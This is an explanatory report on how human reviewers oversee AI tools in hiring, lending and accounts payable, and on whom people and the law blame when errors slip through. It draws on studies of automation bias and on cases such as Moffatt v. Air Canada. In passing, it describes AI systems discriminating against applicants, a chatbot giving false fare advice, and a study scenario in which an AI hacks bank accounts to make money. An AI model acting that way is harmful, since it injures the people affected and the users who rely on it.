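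Without AI, participants picked a mostly white shortlist for well-paid jobs about 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the tool recommended both white candidates and neither of the others, and fell to 9% when it recommended the other two and neither white candidate. In a condition with moderate bias, the tool favoured white candidates 74% of the time, a rate based on tests of real language models, and participants did so 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even people who rated them as poor.

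The participants came from an online panel and had no real vacancies to fill. The experiment also shows how a reviewer can pass on discrimination without making an identifiable mistake. Someone who picked both white men and one Black man had picked three suitable people. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up 1,526 shortlists.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test on people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, to simulate work, and decide how much of a loan to pay back, to simulate borrowing. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these "applicants" and earned money based on how well one of the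 applicants they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which tool they had and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Even when the tool graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking its advice. The discriminatory tool's bias still affected their choices. Professionals working alone favoured women, those using the fair tool showed no gender preference, and those using the discriminatory tool favoured men. The fair tool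 did not remove bias over nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Neither group filtered out the bias, but a difference in tasks may explain why one group copied its tool and the other mostly resisted. The American participants had about a minute for each CV, and the four good candidates were equally qualified, so the recommendation could work as a tie-breaker. The European professionals were choosing between people who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had opinions about which of these mattered.

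Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. They complained that they never learned how well they or the tool had done. Similarly, nobody tells Calder's HR officer how the people she rejected got on elsewhere, so she could check applications for years without getting any better at it.

### Reasons that help and reasons that persuade

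It seems that Calder should give its HR officer reasons along with each rank. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether reasons help. It was run with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose, and 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries to a health competition. One group worked alone, another saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to a UMass seminar abstract, the model was GPT-4 and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

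Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but didn't improve decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which the rationales substantially increased wrongful rejections, meaning rejections of entries that a panel of experts would have let through. Evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. They seem to have read the persuasive text instead of checking the recommendations.

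In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but in the newer version, only the group without rationales did. Nobody knows for certain which early-stage projects deserve to advance, so a "wrong" decision in this study is one that the experts disagreed with. An invoice is different, since there is a fact about who sent it. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might give better advice, though it would probably also write more convincing reasons for its bad advice.

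Loan evaluators benefited more from seeing an algorithm's reasons in a field experiment by Tian Lu, which he describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The lending algorithm was already highly accurate. Lu varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Those who saw them disagreed with the algorithm about as often as those who didn't, but their disagreements were more useful. They overrode it mainly when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other, which reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

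The form of the explanation may account for the difference. A list of factors can contain a contradiction that a loan officer notices, such as a steady income counted as a bad sign. A language model writes a coherent rationale whether or not the recommendation is right, so the reader has fewer contradictions to notice.

Even accurate explanations of an AI system's output can lead people to object to the wrong things. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. In a related case that MIT Sloan describes,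 employees deciding how to allocate products often overruled an algorithm that had explicit rules, because they believed they understood how it worked.

Reviewers may also choose not to look. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender. The study had 2,512 participants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). They saw pairs of unemployed applicants for $10,000 loans. The AI system put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%, and participants could approve both loans or only the safer one. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others earned a dollar if the loan was repaid (Altiorem, *Preference for explainable AI*).

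The HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants with a financial stake in repayment were more eager to see the scores and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the 8.8-point difference almost disappeared. So participants were probably trying not to find out that profitable advice was also discriminatory. Those who learned that the system had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override it.

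A second experiment by Chan closely resembles the case of Calder's planner. Participants considered a borrower whom the AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. Finding out was now worth more, because if the gap had caused the label, they would know the label was unreliable. But they offered 25.6% less. Their offers rose only when Chan took them through this reasoning.

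The planner's CV explained her career break, but the explanation helps Calder's HR officer only if the officer also learns that the model counted the break against the planner. Chan's results suggest that many people in the officer's position would not think to ask.

### Minutes per case

Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV to match the time pressure of real screening, which is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. A recruiting team the same size as in 2022 that tried to read them all would have roughly a third of the time for each.

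More time does not always fix the problem. At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, an AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit from the officers' decisions on loans approved in 2024 with the profit the company would have made by following the model.

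Officers did better than the model in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Some decisions gained several per cent and others lost as much. Officers added more value when they used information the model did not have, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was facing a lawsuit. They added less when an application was complicated, when they did not know the borrower's industry, at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner.

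Complexity did more harm than fatigue. Chen and colleagues attribute about 38% of the explanatory power of their analysis to the two together, compared with about 10% to the officers' extra information. The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot measure how many good borrowers the officers turned away. Still, the result suggests that an accountant may struggle to catch the tool's errors with 96 seconds per invoice, no meeting with the supplier, and often little information that the tool lacks.

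### Attention when the tool is usually right

As a tool improves, a reviewer has less reason to look closely at what it produces. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters tools of different quality to help them assess CVs. Recruiters with the better tool put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one.

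Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes an economic model of the same problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. A simplified version shows why the problem gets worse. Let *c* be what it costs the accountant in effort to check an invoice properly, *p* the chance that the invoice is wrong, and *b* her bonus for each error she catches. If she always finds an error when she looks, checking is worth her while only when *pb* ≥ *c*, which means that

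*b* ≥ *c*/*p*.

If the effort is worth 50 cents to her and 2% of invoices are wrong, the bonus must be at least $25. If the vendor improves the tool so that only 0.2% are wrong, the bonus must be at least $250. A company that relies on penalties would likewise have to make them ten times as harsh. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may sensibly choose to accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people attentive. Planting false invoices would help Calder here too, since it makes errors more common.

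The screen can also direct attention. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do* describes an experiment in which some players of a game received a recommended move, and others received only a signal to slow down and think. The recommendations improved the current move more than the signals did, but the players who received signals also played better in the moves that followed. At Calder, the tool could show the accountant that a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment and leave the conclusion to her.

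Reviewers are also more likely to check an output when checking takes little effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that people may accept fewer wrong answers when the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation change. Showing each invoice beside its purchase order would save the accountant from searching another system, so she could compare more pairs in the same 96 seconds.

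Training has a more mixed record. RAND cites a study of clinical software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the software too much, while novices and experts were better judges of when to trust it. In the University of Washington experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs raised participants' selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%. This effect was small compared with that of the tool's advice.

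### Permission to disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined what help they got. Advisers could override the algorithm's choice. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* retells the case from *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). The advisers had heavy caseloads and too little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. Some local managers discouraged overrides and others prohibited them, because an override attracted attention from higher up.

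Disagreeing with the AI took more explaining than agreeing with it, as in the recruiting team whose members had to justify departing from the AI's recommendation. By requiring that extra explanation, a manager can suppress overrides without punishing anyone. The EDPS holds that people can use their authority over a system only if they do not fear consequences from their own organisation for doing so.

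Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that scores the risk of repeat domestic violence, 95% of the time. A low override rate like this one is hard to interpret without a record of when people disagreed with the system and whether they were right. The software architect Kaan Esendemir told People Managing People that companies usually record the final outcome but do not always record that a person disagreed with the system.

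Employees will often override a model if management wants them to. At the Chinese lender, the model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. The company had brought officers back because a cap on interest rates was causing its model to reject too many applicants, so approving loans the model had refused was a large part of their job. But officers added less value when they were behind their colleagues on approvals or deciding late on a Friday. They probably had targets to meet, and pressure from managers can cause bad overrides as well as prevent good ones.

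Freedom to disagree can improve results when the pressure is weaker. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on companies that let business customers pay later. All the companies used an automated system's recommendations, and half received extra discretion to depart from them. On average, that half reduced their credit risk more.

The European professionals, by contrast, were sometimes free to disagree but did not want to. In the interviews, they described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. An HR officer who thinks that way may never put a candidate back if she believes the head of recruitment mostly wants the vacancies filled.

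### When having to answer makes people check

If people neglect checks because they face no consequences, making them answer for errors should help. The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested this in 2000 with a simulated flying task in which an automated aid was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of commission and omission. This is some evidence for requiring a name on each approval.

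Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that only some kinds make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they decided than in the result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did.

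Calder's arrangements fail to meet most of these conditions. The HR officer answers to the head of recruitment, whose wishes she knows. If the HR director questions her only after the planner complains, she has a strong reason to justify the rejection.

The Chinese lender provides a newer test in a real workplace. In July 2024 it began explicitly judging loan officers by the default rate of the loans they had approved, as well as by how many they approved. Officers then made better use of what they learned about borrowers. Personal connections and the end-of-week rush harmed their decisions less, though pressure from faster colleagues remained a problem. But complexity and fatigue harmed their decisions more than before, apparently because the new policy gave them more to think about. Because the policy applied to every officer at once, other changes at the company may explain part of these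 results.

So accountability seems to correct carelessness and self-interest better than it corrects overload. It can also lead people to avoid things their employer does not measure. Chan's participants had a stronger stake in whether borrowers repaid, which made them less willing to find out whether the system was discriminating. If Calder judged its HR officer on how quickly vacancies are filled, it should expect her to avoid the explanations too.

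Accountability is most likely to improve checking when a closer look would reveal the error and the reviewer has time to look. She also needs to know beforehand that someone will ask how accurate she was and how she reached her decision. A job description that makes her "accountable for AI-assisted rejections" does not meet any of these conditions.

### Errors in one case and errors across thousands

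An ordinary reviewer can be expected to catch a wrong supplier name on an invoice, because she can see that it differs from the name on the purchase order without knowing anything about the model. The closest case in the hiring experiments was the CV from the wrong line of work, which participants left off the shortlist in about 85% of trials despite having only four minutes. The tool never recommended that candidate, so participants did not have to overrule it, but the result suggests that most people notice a plain mismatch.

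The bias against career breaks is much harder to see. Imagine that one in five of Calder's applicants has a career break and that they are as well qualified as the rest. The tool passes 11% of them and 16% of the others, which comes to 15% overall. This is a serious disadvantage. But the HR officer checks rejections, and the share of rejected applicants who have a career break is

(0.20 × 0.89) / 0.85 ≈ 20.9%.

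If the tool treated everyone equally, 20% of rejected applicants would have career breaks. Because it doesn't, the reviewer would see an average of between ten and eleven in a sample of 50 rejections, instead of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need to check about 14,000 rejections, which would take more than five years at 50 a week. She would also need to know how many of all the applicants had career breaks.

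The data scientist, who can compare the two groups' pass rates directly, needs only a little over 2,000 applications for the same chance of detection. On the shortlists, the share of people with career breaks drops from 20% to under 15%, which is roughly what the data scientist noticed in April. Detecting real biases can require far more data. The study that Stanford HAI describes followed 4 million applications to 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool, and found that such tools increase racial bias and repeatedly shut out the same people. A recruiter at one of those employers could not have seen that the same people were being rejected elsewhere.

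In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers or others watch aggregate results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. Fairness between groups is their example of something to monitor across many decisions. Calder has asked its HR officer for real-time oversight, and it would be a mistake to hold her responsible for systemic oversight as well.

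| Error at Calder | What would reveal it | Can the reviewer be expected to catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's name does not match the purchase order | The two documents side by side | Usually, if she has time to compare them |
| The tool approves a bill that Calder paid six weeks ago | A search of past payments | Only if the bill reaches her and her software can search |
| An invoice breaks a spending limit that has changed | The current policy | Only if the invoice reaches her and she knows the new limit |
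| A good applicant falls just below the cut-off | Her CV and the reasons for her rank | Sometimes, if the application is in the sample |
| Applicants with career breaks pass less often | Pass rates for thousands of applicants | No |

Premise 2 is therefore true of some errors and false of others, even for the same reviewer. An accountant who has both documents on her screen and enough time to read them has what she needs to spot the wrong name. Whether she has what she needs to catch the errors in the middle of the table depends on the sample, the software and the written policy, all of which Calder's managers decide.

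## Whom people blame when a person and an AI system fail together

Calder's managers largely decide which errors its reviewers can catch, but people may still blame the reviewers for the errors they miss. Researchers who study how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system usually describe a failure and ask who was responsible. Their findings seem to conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) mentions two earlier studies of cars. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more in every situation the researchers tested.

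### An AI partner instead of a colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a team of two that handles loan applications at a bank. An internal audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants aren't told which member was at fault. Some participants read about a team of two people, and others about a team of a person and an AI system. All participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

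Nyilasy and colleagues ran four of these experiments online, with 1,801 participants in total. In all four, participants gave the person a larger share of the blame when the person's partner was an AI system.

| Experiment | Whom participants judged | The team's mistake | Person's share with a human partner | Person's share with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | Discrimination | 41 | 48 |
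| 2 (602 people) | Another employee | Falsified financial information | 51 | 65–66 |
| 2 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | Loans that customers couldn't afford | 48 | 59 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | Discrimination | 55 | 64 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discrimination | 45 | 56 |

The shift appeared even when people judged themselves. In the fourth experiment, participants protected themselves a little, assigning themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position. But they did this with both human and AI partners, so it didn't cancel the shift. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner still took slightly less than half the responsibility. Their answers varied much more than those of people with a human partner, which suggests that they disagreed about whether an AI system can be responsible.

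Nyilasy and colleagues think the shift comes from perceived autonomy. An AI system works within limits that other people set, so the person working with it looks like the only one free to question or overrule a decision. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous each team member was. Those who saw the person as more autonomous gave that person more responsibility, and this accounted statistically for about 44% of the shift. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit the answer they had just given. The researchers tested two other explanations and found no support for either: that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that people see less of a mind in an AI system than in a colleague.

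The slider may explain part of the result. It had the employee at one end and the partner at the other, with no place for the head of lending or the vendor. Participants who thought that software can't be responsible had to move the slider towards the employee, even if they thought the bank was mostly to blame. All four experiments were about lending, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. The experiments are good evidence that people will choose a person over an AI system when those are the only options, but weaker evidence about whom people blame when they can also choose a manager.

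Suppose two of Calder's accountants used to check each invoice together, and Calder replaces one of them with the tool. The remaining accountant's duties haven't changed, but if the effect carries over to real workplaces, her colleagues will probably assign her more than half of the responsibility for any error she and the tool let through.

### A manual mode that may be no use

Elish's cases suggested that a person with a little control can attract more blame than a person with none. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes one of the experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in the year 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half the participants learned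 that the car could only drive itself, and the others that it had a manual mode the owner had chosen not to use.

The participants who knew of a manual mode condemned the owner more, as measured by questions about moral responsibility, criticism, punishment, anger and liability. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but by a smaller margin than the other participants did. The researchers found the same pattern with a robot surgeon that cut a healthy artery, an AI system that missed a tumour on an X-ray, and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings.

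A further experiment with 454 Americans was designed to explain this. When there was a manual mode, participants saw the person as more of a cause of the accident and were more likely to think that the person could have prevented it. Both beliefs were associated with more blame, even when participants had read that the AI system made fewer mistakes than people do. Arnestad and colleagues point out that the person often lacks the time or ability to take over, so the option may exist only in theory.

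Calder's HR officer has a kind of manual mode, because she can put any candidate in her sample back on the list. But the head of recruitment, not the officer, chose to let the tool rank applicants. That should count in the officer's favour, because people in these experiments may partly have blamed the car owner for choosing to let the car drive.

Giving reviewers an override will probably still be popular. When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice of cars, most wanted the manual mode even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better on its own. Calder's staff might well ask for an override button and then find that people blame them more for having it.

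### An overseer with only one option

Sometimes a system limits what the person overseeing it can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. Something went wrong on each flight, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. It left six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available on the first nine flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

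People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about what was happening. Having more than two options made no further difference to these feelings. The single-option group also made the best decisions on the first nine drone flights, while people with two options did no better than people with six.

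Someone with only one available action could in principle refuse it, but participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, and they worry that designers will add such choices so that overseers keep feeling responsible. Calder would be doing this if it gave its HR officer a second button, "refer to head of recruitment", and the head of recruitment sent every referral straight back.

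On the last flight, participants couldn't prevent the crash whether they had one option or six, but those with six felt more responsible. They may have felt responsible for something they couldn't control. But they had also made more mistakes on earlier flights, and may have had those in mind when they answered.

Surprisingly, judgements about the developer stayed the same in every group. If a system leaves someone a single action and that action crashes the drone, its developer would seem to deserve more of the responsibility. Faas and colleagues did not test why participants didn't think so. It may be because participants learned nothing about what the developer had done, or because they rated each party on a separate scale instead of dividing up a fixed total, so they could take less responsibility themselves without giving more to anyone else. The findings on the AI system are less clear,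 because the paper's abstract says that judgements about it did not change, but the results section reports a difference between people with one option and people with six.

### The same documents under three labels

Companies also choose what to call an AI system, and some now list AI agents on the organisation chart beside staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, give the example of an accounts-payable agent named Heath Ledger. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but it cannot release a payment until a human manager signs off.

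To test whether the drafter's label matters, researchers gave HR managers job descriptions and finance managers budgets, all with errors planted in them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the explanation of who drafted them varied at random. Some managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool, others that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Afterwards, each manager divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leadership.

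Among all 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI system an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues then looked separately at managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organizational charts, and found that the label made a difference for them. The figures below are the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of the label.

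| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | Companies with AI on the chart: AI tool | Companies with AI on the chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-catching score (out of 100) | 48 | 48 | 44 | 37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when a needless request carried a penalty | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability given to themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

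The shift in accountability that Kropp, Bedard and colleagues reported in their article on treating AI agents like employees applies to this subgroup, not to managers in general. Fortune (2026) likewise reported the weaker error-catching as if it applied to everyone who saw the AI employee label. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* separates the two results in the body but not in the opening summary.

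There are good reasons to be cautious about the subgroup. In the initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked at companies with AI agents on their charts. If the share was about the same among the 813, fewer than 190 such managers were spread over three labels. The difference between the two kinds of company was significant at the usual 5% level for error-catching and extra review, but only at the looser 10% level for accountability. Companies with AI on the chart also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, daily use of AI and working in the technology industry did not explain the pattern, but companies were not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts. The paper is also a draft marked as preliminary.

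The extra requests for review may have been reasonable. Managers who asked for another review earned a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and paid a penalty if they had caught more. In the subgroup, the AI employee label made managers more likely to decide correctly whether to ask. They had checked less well, and many of them seem to have realised it. The extra requests still make more work for whoever does the second review.

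As a possible explanation, Wiles said in Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think of it as their own, but might see it differently if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve. Even so, managers in the subgroup who reviewed ALEX-3's work assigned more of the accountability to themselves than to the AI system.

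### Why these results can all be true

Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human partner with an AI system, while Wiles and colleagues compared the same AI system under two names. So an accountant could feel more responsible working with an AI tool than with a colleague, then less responsible once her company starts calling the tool an employee.

The second study compared an AI tool with a person, Alex, so it gives a rough check on the first. Managers gave themselves about 59% of the accountability when an AI tool had drafted the documents and 56% when Alex had. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also limited because the managers were supervising Alex, whereas the bank employees were working alongside their partners.

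Other studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active than when it was switched off. So an accountant who starts using the invoice tool may seem less responsible for errors than she did when she worked alone, but more responsible than if she had shared the work with another accountant.

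Most of the results also fit the idea that people hold someone more responsible when that person seems freer to choose. A manual mode makes the car's owner look freer, and having only one option makes the drone's overseer feel less free. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people each read one of three versions of a legal decision. As the AI system's part in the decision grew, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI system's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Giving an AI system a job title may also make it look more independent, at least to managers whose companies take the title seriously. Similarly, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw a more human-like mind in an AI system blamed it more and tended to blame the company behind it less.

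Blame also depends on who is judging and how much they know about the person's options. The drone overseers knew exactly how few options they had, while the people who judged the car's owner knew only that a manual mode existed. Something similar could happen at Calder, where the HR officer knows that she sees ranks without reasons, but a colleague in another department knows only that she could have put the planner back on the list.

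The kind of mistake seems to affect how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system less than one might expect. In the lending experiments, the shift towards the person was about as large for wrong file numbers as for falsified financial information. But in those stories nobody knew who had caused the problem. When people do know, they tend to blame whoever broke the rule. Meier, Wylie and Laham found this in two studies of independent people and machines in *Who's to Blame?*, regardless of which one broke the rule. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI system more than the user.

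The kind of harm may matter more to which person gets blamed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed developers more when a system discriminated, and blamed its users more when a patient died. People who heard about the planner's rejection might therefore blame the vendor first if they were also told that the tool treated career breaks unfairly. If they heard only that Calder had turned down a good candidate, they might blame the HR officer. The documents that Wiles and colleagues used contained ordinary errors that harmed no one, so their results provide little evidence about blame after someone has been harmed.

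### What managers and workers say

Surveys can offer more candidates for blame than a two-ended slider. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential error. The most common answers were the employee using the agent, the employee's manager and the risk team, each with roughly a quarter of responses. About one in ten held the vendor responsible, and about one in ten were unsure.

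Some of this disagreement may come from people imagining different cases. Entrepreneur describes an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. The employee made a mistake in the instructions, and the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Respondents have good reason to choose the employee if they picture that case, where the employee had partly built the system, but much less reason if they picture Calder's HR officer. The split also suggests that many companies have not settled who is responsible, so managers at the same company could easily disagree about whom to investigate first.

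Workers in one survey gave employees a much smaller share of the blame. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a poll of 514 Americans in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Each participant read about a mistake in a safety procedure that led to a serious injury. They were randomly assigned a version in which the procedure was written by a person, drafted by AI and then reviewed, or drafted by AI without review.

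When nobody had reviewed the AI draft, 56% blamed the company's leadership or its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. This looks very different from the Wharton result, but both the questions and the respondents differed. An employee who handles a document may have had no say in its contents, and people can easily see a skipped review as a management failure.

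The reviewed version is more worrying for reviewers, because fewer respondents blamed leadership or the safety department when AI had drafted the procedure and someone had checked it (39%) than when a person had written it (49%). Tilo doesn't report whom respondents blamed instead. If they blamed the reviewer, then adding a check protects senior managers from blame whether or not the check works. The poll can't settle this, but a follow-up could easily include the question.

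Managers and workers also disagreed about how much checking happens. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviews AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. A leader who believes a thorough review took place will naturally think the reviewer missed something. Only 18% of respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. The poll comes from TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment and has some interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to favour one answer about blame.

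### What opinions can show about fairness

These studies help predict whom people will blame, which is useful to anyone designing a reviewer's job, but they can't show that the person blamed deserves it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were all willing to hold a human responsible for harm that an AI system caused while that person was in charge. Philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist can take this as support, while those who believe in the gaps can read it as a warning that people will find someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. The philosopher John Danaher calls this danger a retribution gap.

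Opinions would matter more for fairness if they showed that people reject the principle behind the reviewers' defence, that it is fair to blame someone only for what they could have known about and prevented without unreasonable effort or sacrifice. A principle that most people reject after careful thought would need a stronger defence. But the experiments show little sign of this. People left with one option felt less responsible, which fits the principle. Those who condemned the car's owner for having a manual mode were also more inclined to think that he could have prevented the crash. They seem to agree that control matters, but to overestimate how much he had. That would be a factual mistake even if most people made it.

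Calder could use this distinction when it investigates a complaint. Anyone giving an opinion on the HR officer should first know that she sees ranks but not the reasons for them, that she checks only a sample of rejections, and that the planner's application wasn't in it. Some might still blame her, and Calder could then ask what they think she should have done.

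## What law and professional rules require of employers and reviewers

If the planner sues, a court will decide whether Calder owes her compensation. A regulator might separately examine whether Calder broke the rules for using such a tool, and Calder would have to decide whether it could fairly put a warning on the HR officer's file. These questions can have different answers. The employer usually compensates the person harmed, even when an employee made the mistake. Regulators also deal mainly with organisations, although courts and professional bodies can punish individual lawyers and accountants. Workplace discipline falls on the employee and should depend on what that person did.

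### Who compensates the person harmed

In most legal systems, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, can do the most to make it safer, and can insure against the cost, which an employee often could not pay.

Companies are also liable for their own conduct, which matters when no employee was careless. Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares before travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow that, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal replied that the chatbot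 was part of the airline's website, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including costs.

This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal held the airline liable even though no employee had checked the chatbot's answer. If Air Canada had employed someone to approve each answer, Moffatt's claim against the company would have been at least as strong.

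The planner would probably bring a discrimination claim, arguing that the tool's preference for unbroken employment puts women at a disadvantage. Under American federal law, most appeals courts allow such claims only against the employer, so the HR officer would not be personally liable. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 can make an employee liable alongside her employer, but she has a defence if the employer told her that her actions were lawful and she reasonably believed it. The HR officer might well have that defence if her director had assured her that the vendor had tested the tool for bias.

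The main issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the software discriminates.

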